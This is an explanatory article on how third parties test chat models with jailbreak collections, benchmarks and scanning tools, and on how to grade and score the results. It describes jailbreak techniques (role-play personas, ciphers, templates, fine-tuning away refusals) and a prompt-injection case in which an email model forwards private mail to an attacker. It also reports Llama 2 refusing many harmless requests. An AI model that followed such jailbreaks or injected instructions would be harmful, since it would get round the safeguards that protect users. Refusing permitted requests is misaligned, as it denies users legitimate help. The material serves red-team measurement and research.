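# Jailbreak Collections for Testing Chat Models, and the Legal and Ethical Limits on Third-Party Red-Teaming

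## Jailbreaks, collections and the people who test with them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to give help that its developer's safeguards are meant to refuse or block, such as writing working malware or explaining how to synthesize a nerve agent. Chat models are large language models that answer typed messages, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Users look for jailbreaks and share the ones that work through forums, chat servers and code repositories. Researchers gather these inputs, or write their own, and store them as jailbreak collections that anyone can rerun on other models. People with no connection to an AI company often use the collections to test how well its model resists jailbreaks. This is a form of red-teaming, a term from military exercises and computer security for testing a system by attacking it.

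### The service behind the chat window

Most people who use a large language model never have a copy of it. The provider, the company that offers the model, runs it on its own or rented computers. Customers send text through a website or an application programming interface (API), which other software uses. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 security studies, divides such a service into five layers. The lowest layer is the trained model. The second is the software that runs the model for many customers at once. The third is the interface, which checks who is calling, limits the number of calls and applies content rules. The fourth assembles the full text that the model receives, which usually includes standing instructions (the system prompt) as well as the user's message. The fifth is the reply and whatever people or programs do with it.

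A safeguard is any measure that the developer or provider takes to stop the model from giving forbidden help, or to catch people who seek it. In refusal training, the developer further trains a model that can already produce text to decline certain requests. Separate from the model, an input filter screens the user's message and an output filter screens the reply, often with a classifier, a second model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. In account monitoring, the provider keeps logs, looks for signs of misuse over a longer period and can ban the user. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists all of these in its guide to attacks on machine learning, and cautions that a filter can fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

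Anthropic said in July 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5 has classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity requests, alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues for such layering on the grounds that no single safeguard should have to be relied on alone. But with layered safeguards, a tester can't tell from a refusal alone whether the model declined or a filter stopped the message before the model produced anything.

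The provider can also change any layer without telling its users. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change over time. They block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic can widen or narrow this margin without changing the chat model, and it chose a wider one for Fable 5 than for earlier models. An outsider who ran the same collection before and after the margin was widened might record fewer successes and wrongly attribute the drop to the model.

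Outsiders have trouble confirming which model they tested. Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer who sees only individual replies cannot tell whether the provider has substituted another model. They cite an audit by Gao and colleagues, who in mid-2024 compared nine companies' hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with the original weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Of the 31 access points tested, 11 gave measurably different output. Without the original weights, a tester can only compare new replies with earlier ones, which may show that something has changed but not what. NIST therefore treats any evaluation as a measurement of one moment.

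### What counts as a jailbreak

Definitions differ over whether a jailbreak has to work. NIST counts any attack in which the model's main user intends to get around restrictions on its output. Kumari's *Explained*, a November 2026 article in the newspaper Business Standard, reports that Microsoft defines a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. Success is the more useful criterion for testing, but it ties the label to a particular model and date. A text in a collection got past some model's safeguards once, or its author claimed that it did, and the tester wants to find out whether it is still a jailbreak for the model being tested.

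Whether an input counts as a jailbreak depends on the developer's policy. For example, Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts and does not try to stop users from extracting them, so an input that extracts one does not bypass any restriction.

A jailbreak's success is also a poor measure of its harm. Kumari notes that the consequences depend on what the model can do and what it has access to, so a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean that anyone has broken into a company or stolen its data. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks includes a hypothetical case built on Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw when it became public in December 2021 would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

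Someone who asks a model for malware outright has made a harmful request but has not attempted a jailbreak, and if the model complies, there was no working safeguard to get past. Careful testers therefore also try the same requests without a jailbreak. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, makes this comparison in its jailbreak benchmark, which measures the difference between a model's safety under normal conditions and its safety under attack. MLCommons calls this difference the resilience gap. A small gap does not always mean that a model is safe, because a model that answered most harmful requests without any persuasion would have one too.

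Prompt injection here means hostile text that reaches a model through a source the user did not write, such as a document or a website. An attacker might email hidden instructions to someone whose email program uses a language model, and the model might then forward private messages to the attacker. The user is the victim in this case, but the attacker in a jailbreak. Zhou and colleagues observe that jailbreak researchers therefore assume a malicious user and an honest provider, while prompt injection researchers assume an innocent user and a malicious third party.

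Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* warns that people often conflate the two terms. It defines prompt injection as overriding the developer's instructions, which a user can also do. NIST calls this direct prompt injection when the user does it, and uses "indirect" for text that arrives from outside. The techniques also overlap, since an attacker can plant a jailbreak inside a web page.

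Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, and some providers sell it as a service. It can remove a model's refusals. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which Qi and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They call this jailbreaking too, although it changes the model itself, while the jailbreaks in a collection change only the input. The altered model may then answer harmful requests even when they aren't disguised.

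### Template and test request

Most jailbreaks in a collection combine a reusable template with a test request that changes from one attempt to the next. The template might be a role-play frame or a rule for encoding or translating text the tester supplies. The test request is the forbidden request inserted into the template.

A formula makes the division exact. Simplifying the notation in *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, let *x* be the test request, *T* the template and *M* the model with its safeguards. The jailbreak is then *T*(*x*) and the reply is *M*(*T*(*x*)). The attempt succeeds if

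Judge(*M*(*T*(*x*)), *x*) = true,

where the judge is the person, program or model that decides whether a reply counts as a success. The judge compares the reply with the bare request *x*, and not with the full jailbreak, because a template can alter the request's wording so much that its intent no longer shows. A model may play along with a role-play at length and never supply what *x* asked for. That attempt has failed.

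The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a stated grading rule counts as successful.

A model can resist a template with one kind of request and comply with another, so an ASR means little to a reader who does not know which requests were tested. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested SpaceXAI's chat model Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5, with 500 templates assembled by an experienced red-teamer. They looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning templates that work on most test requests in a domain, with a threshold of 75 per cent. Ten templates were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but for chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber requests, Grok 4.5 had a comparable or larger number of universal jailbreaks.

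### Who does the testing

Providers test their own models, and their staff can examine layers that no customer sees. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage from research to public release. Providers also invite outside specialists, who follow the provider's instructions and often work under a confidentiality agreement.

Companies that build products on someone else's model pay for access and write their own system prompts, so a test of a bank's customer-service assistant covers the bank's instructions as well as the provider's model and filters. Some of these companies buy access through a reseller, which makes it less certain which model is being tested.

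Independent testers can use only the access that a provider sells or gives them. Timm and colleagues, who work with the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, sent their jailbreaks to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI through the companies' APIs. The first stage combined each of 1,500 templates with 40 test requests, for a total of 60,000 attempts per model. Such traffic must look much like an attack to a provider that monitors its accounts.

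In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI called the benchmark independent and said that it had tested four leading models under identical conditions. The conditions in fact differed slightly, because Timm and colleagues first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 at a high one. This setting controls how much a model deliberates before it answers. The researchers expect more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak, which would have put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, but those two still came out best.

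A third-party tester tests a model without being its provider or working under the provider's direction. The term covers independent researchers and companies that build on the model, but not the provider's staff or contractors. People who report a finding to the provider on their own initiative are still third-party testers. Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, whereas Anthropic keeps its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks tightly closed.

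Published research gives some reason for more outside testing of live services. In the literature that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, researchers tested defences on live services at less than half the rate they tested attacks. Much of what the public knows about defences therefore comes from laboratory tests or from the companies that sell the models.

### Breaking a contract and breaking a law

A person who opens an account with a provider accepts its terms, meaning the contract and usage policies that come with access. If the person breaks them, the provider can close the account without going to court, and may be able to sue for any loss. Breaking the terms is a breach of contract, which is not in itself a crime.

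A statute applies to people whether or not they have agreed to it. Depending on the statute, a breach can lead to prosecution, a regulator's fine or a private lawsuit, and the provider's goodwill may not prevent this. For example, some material is illegal to produce or possess even if the provider has no objection to the test that produced it.

Computer-misuse laws commonly forbid accessing a computer without authorisation, and a provider's terms are one indication of what it has authorised. A prosecutor or a company might therefore argue that a tester who broke the terms also broke the law. How far courts accept this argument depends on the country and the wording of the statute. A provider can close a tester's account even if the tester committed no offence, and complying with the terms does not guarantee that the testing is legal.

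Before running a published collection against a provider's model, a tester needs to know what the test measures, because it targets a stack of safeguards that outsiders cannot inspect. The tester also needs to know how long the material stays useful. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched against the exact texts. Finally, the tester needs to know who is allowed to run such a test.

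## Where public collections come from and what they contain

Testers can get jailbreaks to rerun from three kinds of public collection. User collections hold texts that people posted on forums, chat servers and websites. Research benchmarks combine a fixed list of test requests with attacks that researchers ran themselves, and some store each attack text along with the model's reply. Scanning tools bundle many attack techniques and run them against a model the tester chooses. The three kinds overlap a lot, because benchmarks include templates from user websites and scanning tools load their requests from benchmarks.

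### Jailbreaks gathered from users

Shen, Chen and colleagues describe *Do Anything Now* (2023) as the first systematic study of the jailbreaks that users share. The paper, named after a persona in an early role-play jailbreak, first appeared in August 2023. The May 2024 version covers posts from December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, to December 2023. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts (texts that users give to a model) from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They classed 1,405 of the prompts, about 9 per cent, as jailbreaks.

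To separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, the researchers relied mostly on users' own labels. On two of the Reddit forums, they took the posts that users had tagged as jailbreaks or bypasses. They took everything from the third forum and one of the websites, because both existed only for jailbreaks. Two of the researchers sorted the existing datasets by hand. None of this involved running the texts on a model, so "jailbreak" in this collection means that somebody presented the text as one. Three people each labelled a random sample of 200 supposed jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. Their agreement was nearly perfect, at 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement, but this score doesn't measure how often the users' tags were right.

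Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

The study's 131 "jailbreak communities" are groups of similar texts, not people. Shen and colleagues measured how many single-character edits would turn each jailbreak into every other, linked sufficiently similar pairs, and used a standard algorithm to find clusters of linked texts. About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine jailbreaks, and these circulated for 42 days on average. The larger clusters lasted 208 days and spread across about seven sources. Their techniques included role-play, claims of special privileges and fictional worlds with different rules.

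For their experiments the researchers built a set of 107,250 samples, which contains far fewer questions than its size suggests. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, ranging from malware to legal advice, which makes 390 questions. The researchers put each question into 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 largest clusters, and ran every combination five times:

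13 × 30 × 55 × 5 = 107,250.

On March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the average attack success rate was 68.5 per cent for both models, and five of the 55 jailbreaks exceeded 95 per cent on both. Without any jailbreak, GPT-3.5 still answered 41 per cent of the questions and GPT-4 answered 44 per cent. Jailbreaks raised GPT-3.5's rate on illegal activity from 5 to 52 per cent but lowered its rate on political lobbying from 97 to 90 per cent, because some templates provoked refusals that the plain question did not. The overall average therefore understates the jailbreaks' effect on requests that the models normally refused.

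Shen and colleagues also write that the earliest of the five strongest jailbreaks had "persisted online" for over 240 days, but this only means that people could still find it, and doesn't show that it still worked. The 95 per cent results come from fixed versions of the two models, and most of the tested jailbreaks had stopped working on GPT-3.5 by its November 2023 version.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, searched many of the same places and ended up with 448 jailbreaks. They left out duplicates and texts that users had voted down, but kept modified versions of well-known jailbreaks. Almost half (218) had the model simulate another AI system or a less restricted version of itself, and another 141 used role-play. They wrote 161 test requests and had people grade the replies on a four-step scale, from a refusal to a detailed answer.

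Yu and colleagues reported much lower success rates than Shen and colleagues, although the two collections came from overlapping sources. Across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, Yu's averages for the different strategies ran from 20 to 29 per cent. Yu counted any reply short of a denial as a success, whereas Shen required an actual answer, so the grading rules can't explain the lower rates. The choice of requests probably explains part of the difference. Yu's list has no categories for legal advice, financial advice or political lobbying, which the GPT models in Shen's study often answered without a jailbreak. But even on illegal activity alone, Shen's rate for GPT-3.5 was about twice Yu's averages, so the model versions and the particular jailbreaks must matter too.

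### Benchmarks with fixed requests and stored attacks

Research benchmarks use a fixed set of test requests so that researchers can compare attacks and models fairly. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine incompatible test set-ups in earlier work and proposed a common one, *HarmBench*. It contains 510 test requests, which they call behaviours. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with background material that the model has to use, and 110 come with an image.

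HarmBench's developers started from the usage policies of four AI companies and removed requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. They also wanted some requests to be hard to fulfil without a language model. One of them searched Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen requests from each of three datasets. The search found answers to half of the requests from AdvBench, an older and widely used list, and 55 per cent of those from another dataset, but none of the HarmBench requests that include background material. A jailbreak that succeeds on AdvBench may therefore give an attacker little more than a search engine would.

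HarmBench is also a program for producing attacks. Mazeika and colleagues used it to run 18 attack methods, including a set of human-written jailbreaks, against 33 models, and released the resulting attack texts in February 2024. They set aside 100 requests for developing attacks and defences and 410 for the final test, and asked users not to tune anything on the test requests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) rates the benchmark as especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training.

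JailbreakBench is smaller but more fully documented. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained in *JailbreakBench* that many existing datasets contained duplicates and requests that no model could fulfil. Their list has 100 distinct requests, ten in each of ten categories. They wrote 55 themselves and took the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and HarmBench's predecessor. Each entry gives the request, its category, its origin and the opening words of a compliant answer.

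Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with one to describe real cases of charity fraud. The harmless requests help identify models that refuse too much. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than 60 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent for Vicuna, another open model. Llama 2 also completely resisted two of the benchmark's first four attacks, but some of that resistance may have come from a general tendency to refuse.

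The archive of attacks is the most useful part for someone who wants to repeat a test. For each attempt, it stores the exact text, the model's reply, the verdict and the number of queries the attacker needed. It started with four attacks: a hand-written template from a user website, a method in which one model writes jailbreaks for another, and two that use automated search. Chao and colleagues invited other researchers to add their own.

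Newer benchmarks are less open. MLCommons released the first full version of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models with downloadable weights, using 264 test requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. The benchmark applies 12 known attacks, but the results exclude one that the automated judge could not handle. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1 per cent without a jailbreak to 18.7 per cent with one.

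MLCommons publishes its classification of attacks, its grading rules and its pooled results, but not the attack texts, the templates or the code that applies them. Maple and colleagues argue that attackers could use the withheld material, and that developers could train their models on it and raise their scores without making the models more robust. They cite research which found that most public benchmarks stop being informative almost immediately. Other projects have adopted partial remedies. SORRY-Bench restricts access to its dataset and issues new versions, and JBDistill generates fresh prompts. MLCommons keeps the complete evidence and lets authorised auditors and researchers examine it under controlled conditions.

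The collections that anyone can download and rerun, such as HarmBench, JailbreakBench and those of Shen and Yu, date from 2023 and 2024, so providers have had years to study them. The newest set may well be a better test, but a third-party tester can't run it without permission.

### Tools that bundle many techniques

Scanning tools let a tester run many techniques without writing code for each. Well-known open-source examples are Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a similar research system, turns attacks from published papers into programs that all run in the same way.

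Its evaluation software separates the requests, the attack and the judge, so the tester can change one without changing the others. To start a run, the tester picks an attack from a registry and names the target model. The software can load the requests from AdvBench, JailbreakBench or the tester's own file. It then sends the attempts, several at a time if desired, and can try each request more than once. The judge returns a yes or no for every reply. The software saves the settings, the costs and the result of every attempt to a file, and the tester can resume an interrupted run.

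Running attacks from a tool's registry makes their results easier to compare, because the tool uses the same requests and the same judge for every attack. But the same technique name can refer to different inputs. Some attacks use a second model to write their jailbreaks, so the inputs can vary between runs, and an update to the tool can change them again. To repeat a test, others need the version of the tool and the log of what it sent, as well as the report that a model "passed" a named technique.

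Developers also disagree about how far to standardise attacks. Mazeika and colleagues included attack code in HarmBench so that researchers could compare methods fairly. Chao and colleagues chose not to standardise attacks because they expected attackers to tailor their methods to each defence. If a tool's bundled attack fails, another version of the same technique may still work.

### What a usable record needs

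A jailbreak is much easier to interpret if the tester knows some of its history. The table lists the details to look for, or to record when adding a jailbreak to a collection.

| Field | What it should contain | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the text first appeared and when someone last tested it | The provider may have seen it before releasing the model |
| Source | The forum, paper or tool version | Others can trace copies and check the context |
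| Target version | The exact model, system prompt and settings | A success on one version may not carry over to another |
| Licence | Who allows reuse, and on what conditions | Public text is not always free to copy |
| Label | Who called the text a jailbreak, and on what evidence | A user's tag is weaker evidence than a graded reply |

JailbreakBench comes close to this standard because it keeps the model's reply as well as the verdict, and automatically records the evaluation date for new leaderboard entries. User collections usually include a source and a label but no record of a successful reply. Licensing is a particular problem for them because the compiler may not be able to grant rights in posts that strangers wrote. HarmBench avoids a similar problem by storing only cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of the copyrighted works it tests for.

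Duplicates distort a test by counting one idea many times. If 40 of the 100 templates in a collection are versions of a single persona and all of them work, the provider can lower the ASR by 40 percentage points just by blocking that persona. Removing exact copies does not solve this. Yu and colleagues kept the variants in their collection and noticed that many differed only in the fictional character's name and performed about equally well. Shen and colleagues used a better remedy, taking the same number of jailbreaks from each large cluster so that a persona with many variants had no more weight than any other.

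When the date is missing, a tester can't tell a jailbreak that has stopped working from one that never worked. Two of the 14 sources in Shen's collection have no dates. JailbreakBench's leaderboard dates its hand-written template, the most popular one on the website Jailbreak Chat, to March 2023. The template succeeded on 90 per cent of requests to Vicuna but on none to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The OpenAI models in the test were versions from November 2023 and January 2024, and Chao and colleagues think that OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was so popular. What appears to be the same template was the strongest of four that Yu and colleagues found to work across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2. Without the dates, a reader of the JailbreakBench results might conclude that it had only ever worked on weak models.

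Testing with popular jailbreaks can bias the results in either direction. Users vote for texts that work, which raises the success rate at first, but popularity also attracts the provider's attention, which lowers it later. Less popular texts are not necessarily weaker. Shen and colleagues tested 129 jailbreaks from the smaller clusters on GPT-3.5 and found an average attack success rate of 64 per cent, only slightly below that of the large clusters. Sixteen of them exceeded 95 per cent.

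Public collections also miss jailbreaks that users keep private. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, for fear of detection. The jailbreaks that do become public mostly target one model. On FlowGPT, the largest of the websites, about 90 per cent of the jailbreaks targeted GPT-3.5 and fewer than 3 per cent targeted GPT-4.

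### The people who wrote the posts

Someone who shares a jailbreak on a forum has not agreed to be in a research dataset. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that online posts can contain personal information. They did not try to identify anyone, reported results in aggregate and promised to release only anonymised data. Their institutional review board, which oversees research ethics, did not regard the work as human subjects research because the data were public and the researchers had no contact with the users. By contrast, when Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people to write jailbreaks for a separate experiment, an ethics board approved the study beforehand.

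How public some of the posts were is debatable. People can join a Discord server only through an invitation link, and Shen and colleagues describe the platform as private and enclosed. But they found the servers in an open directory, so nearly anyone could have joined. The users who asked others not to spread their jailbreaks evidently expected a smaller audience, although they wanted to keep the provider from noticing.

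Removing usernames gives limited protection, because searching for a distinctive passage online may lead to the original post and its author. Details about behaviour can also identify people. The study names the six Discord servers and reports how many jailbreaks the most active account posted, on how many servers and over how many months. Other members could probably work out whose account it was. Being identified may harm the poster, since posting a working jailbreak can be evidence of a breach of the provider's terms.

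A tester who only wants to rerun a template doesn't need the author's name. The date, source type and text are enough for most purposes, and a link to the original post can stay in a separate file with restricted access. Deleted posts are harder to handle. Shen and colleagues took their Reddit posts from third-party archives, which may keep a copy after the author deletes the original.

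## How a deployed model is tested and scored

The tester's choices at each step, from picking the requests to grading the replies, can greatly change the attack success rate. Many published comparisons of these rates therefore don't support the conclusions people draw from them, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026).

### Choosing the requests and running them plain

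A useful test request asks for something the provider forbids and the model can supply. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applied both conditions to its set of 313 requests, keeping only those that the major providers' latest models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. Graders can check such answers against known facts, and a published reply gives attackers little that they couldn't find themselves.

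Requests that aren't really forbidden inflate the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had based on companies' usage policies. Without a jailbreak, the models in Chu's study answered 31 to 52 per cent of these requests. For political requests, Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten political requests. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

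The tester should also finalize the list of templates before the run, because dropping those that fail would raise the attack success rate without any change in the model.

The tester then sends every request without a template, as a baseline, and needs to give each one as many tries as the jailbreaks get. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu's plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies highly random, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in Chu's study reached 88 per cent on the same model, also with about 50 tries per request. The two teams used slightly different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the jailbreak may have added little to what repeating the plain requests achieved.

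### Recording the model and the route to it

A tester can often reach what looks like the same model through the provider's app, the provider's API or a cloud company that resells access. In the app, the provider writes the system prompt, chooses the settings and may add material from earlier conversations. Through the API, the tester can usually write the system prompt and choose some of the settings. A reseller may run a different version of the model or apply its own filters. Because of these differences, a jailbreak that works through one route may fail through another.

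The system prompt alone can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on seven downloadable models in their default state. They then reran the same attack texts after a system prompt had given the model one of five personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted. These prompts were not intended to affect safety. One attack's success rate rose from 2 to 58 per cent on Llama 2 7B, while another's fell from 54 to 2 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. At least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack.

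No personality was safe or unsafe in general. The conscientious one produced the rise of 56 percentage points on Llama 2 7B, but it raised the success rates of the other two attacks on that model by only four points and zero. Ordinary role prompts that users share had similar effects, changing a default success rate of 14 per cent by between −10 and +50 points. Chance can't explain the main results, because Park and colleagues set the models to give the same reply every time. Plain requests had a success rate of zero under every personality, so testing them alone would not have revealed the differences.

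Park and colleagues' figures show that a tester who uses the API with an empty system prompt should not report the result as a test of the app. They worked with small open models, not commercial services, so their figures don't measure how far a particular app differs from its API.

The log should record the date, route, exact model version, system prompt and all settings, along with every input and reply. It should also keep error messages, since a filter may have produced them. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their paper because existing logs lacked the detail they needed to recalculate old results. The log should also include the judge's version, since Souly and colleagues warn that a judge that runs on another company's service can change without notice, just as the tested model can.

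### Repeating each attempt

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can fail once and succeed the next time. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With a 2 per cent chance per try and 50 tries, this comes to 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent.

The single-try rate is useful for measuring how often a jailbreak works for someone who pastes it in once, and the best-of-50 rate for someone who keeps trying. Comparing one with the other is a mistake, and Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a paper by Huang and colleagues. Huang's team reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own method, which varies the model's settings, and 31 per cent for GCG, an automated search for text to add to a request. However, Huang's team could choose from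 392 replies per request with their own method and had only one with GCG. Over 392 independent tries, even a 1 per cent chance of success per try gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one success.

Repeated tries are not always independent. A model set to remove randomness gives the same reply each time, so further tries add nothing. If the tries share a conversation, earlier refusals may influence later replies. The provider may also notice the repetition and restrict the account.

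The formula is also wrong when *p* is an average over requests that differ in difficulty. If a jailbreak always works on one request in 50 and never on the other 49, its average success rate is 2 per cent. After 50 tries per request the rate is still 2 per cent, but the formula gives 64 per cent.

Results from Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, fit this pattern. Topol sent 60 HarmBench requests to three small models on a laptop, repeating each word for word up to ten times or until the model complied. The share of requests that Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini had not complied with was 57 per cent after five tries and 48 per cent after ten. If every request had the same chance of succeeding on every try, the second figure would have been about 32 per cent (0.57 × 0.57). Llama 3.2's share fell from 92 to 90 per cent, where equal chances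 would have given 85. Qwen 3's fell from 97 to 93 per cent, close to the expected 94, but only four of the requests to it succeeded.

Phi-3 Mini probably answered the easy requests in the early tries, leaving the hard ones for later. Topol suggests instead that the model's safeguards weaken during the first six tries. But each try began a new conversation, so the model had no memory of earlier tries and they could not have weakened its safeguards.

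Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 5 per cent of failed replies as successful, and its errors are independent, it has a 92 per cent chance of marking at least one of 50 failed tries at the same request as a success. A best-of-50 success rate can therefore be almost entirely false unless a person checks the replies the judge marked as successful.

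### Grading the replies

The simplest judge is a program that looks for refusal phrases and counts every other reply as a success. It gives full credit even when the model agrees to help but supplies nothing useful. Souly and colleagues encountered such replies when they tried to reproduce a reported 43 per cent success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

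In one study, five people rated 1,361 replies, most of them to jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). On average, phrase matching scored the replies 0.48 higher than the people did, and four methods that prompted a language model to act as judge scored them 0.15 to 0.35 higher. OpenAI's moderation filter, which detects harmful content in general, scored them 0.16 lower. HarmBench's specially trained classifier was almost unbiased.

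So was the team's own judge, StrongREJECT. It has a language model decide whether the reply is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not) and rate how specific and how convincing it is. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, it calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Refusals and enthusiastic replies with no content both score zero. Souly and colleagues used this judge to test 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most scored far lower than their inventors had claimed. But the models were still vulnerable, because an attacker who picked the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on each model.

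*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of replies that people had already graded. JADES did best and StrongREJECT came second. JADES splits the request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly counted 5.8 per cent of the failed jailbreaks in the first set as successes, and 3.9 per cent in the second. JADES's developers built the first set, which might have favoured it, but the second came from the developers of JailMeter, a competing judge.

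Mu also shows why a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single yes-or-no verdict, correctly classified 85.5 per cent of the 330 replies in the second set. But only 73 of the replies were successful jailbreaks, and more than a third of the replies it flagged were failed attempts. False alarms make up a larger share of flagged replies when successes are rarer, as they are with a well-defended model.

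### What a jailbroken model can still do

Souly and colleagues proposed that empty compliance occurs because a jailbreak that makes a model more willing to answer can also make it less able to. To separate the two effects, they tested the jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained it not to refuse, so any drop in the quality of its answers had to come from lost ability. They also used the same jailbreaks to ask GPT-4o harmless exam questions, which gave it nothing to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

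Stronger models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers rather than academic papers. The researchers used multiple-choice science questions, mainly in biology, as a substitute for harmful tasks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7 per cent.

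Much of the difference came from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used to disguise the text. Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode the question, while the Opus models could decode it and still answer correctly. Jailbreaks harmed reasoning more than recall. The average loss across all models was 21.8 per cent on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12 per cent on the one that demanded the least. In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40 per cent. A multiple-choice result may therefore overstate how well a jailbroken model would carry out a long project.

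A strange or heavily encoded jailbreak may still produce a useful answer, so a judge has to decode the reply and grade its content. A judge that can't read the cipher will probably record a successful jailbreak as a failure.

### Calculating the attack success rate

For *n* attempts, the formula is

ASR = (number of attempts that the judge counts as successes) / *n*.

If the tester repeats attempts, the report must say whether *n* counts single tries or whole sets of tries.

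The judge's error rates make it possible to correct this figure. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. On average, the judge will flag

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

of all attempts. Solving for α gives

α = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two authors who published it in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that it requires a judge that does better than guessing, meaning that its TPR is higher than its FPR.

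Take an invented example. A tester puts 50 requests into each of 20 templates and makes 1,000 attempts. The judge flags 80 replies, so the observed ASR is 8 per cent. Human grading of a separate sample suggests that the judge catches 90 per cent of real successes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of failures. The corrected rate is

(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 per cent. There were probably about 35 real successes, of which the judge caught 32. The other 48 flags were false alarms. With so few flags, the tester could also have a person read all 80, and then check a sample of the unflagged replies for successes that the judge missed.

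The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the judge actually flagged 3 per cent of failures instead of 5, the corrected rate would be 5.7 per cent. With a poor judge that caught 60 per cent of successes and flagged 40 per cent of failures, the denominator would be 0.2, so each percentage point of error in the observed rate would become five points in the corrected rate.

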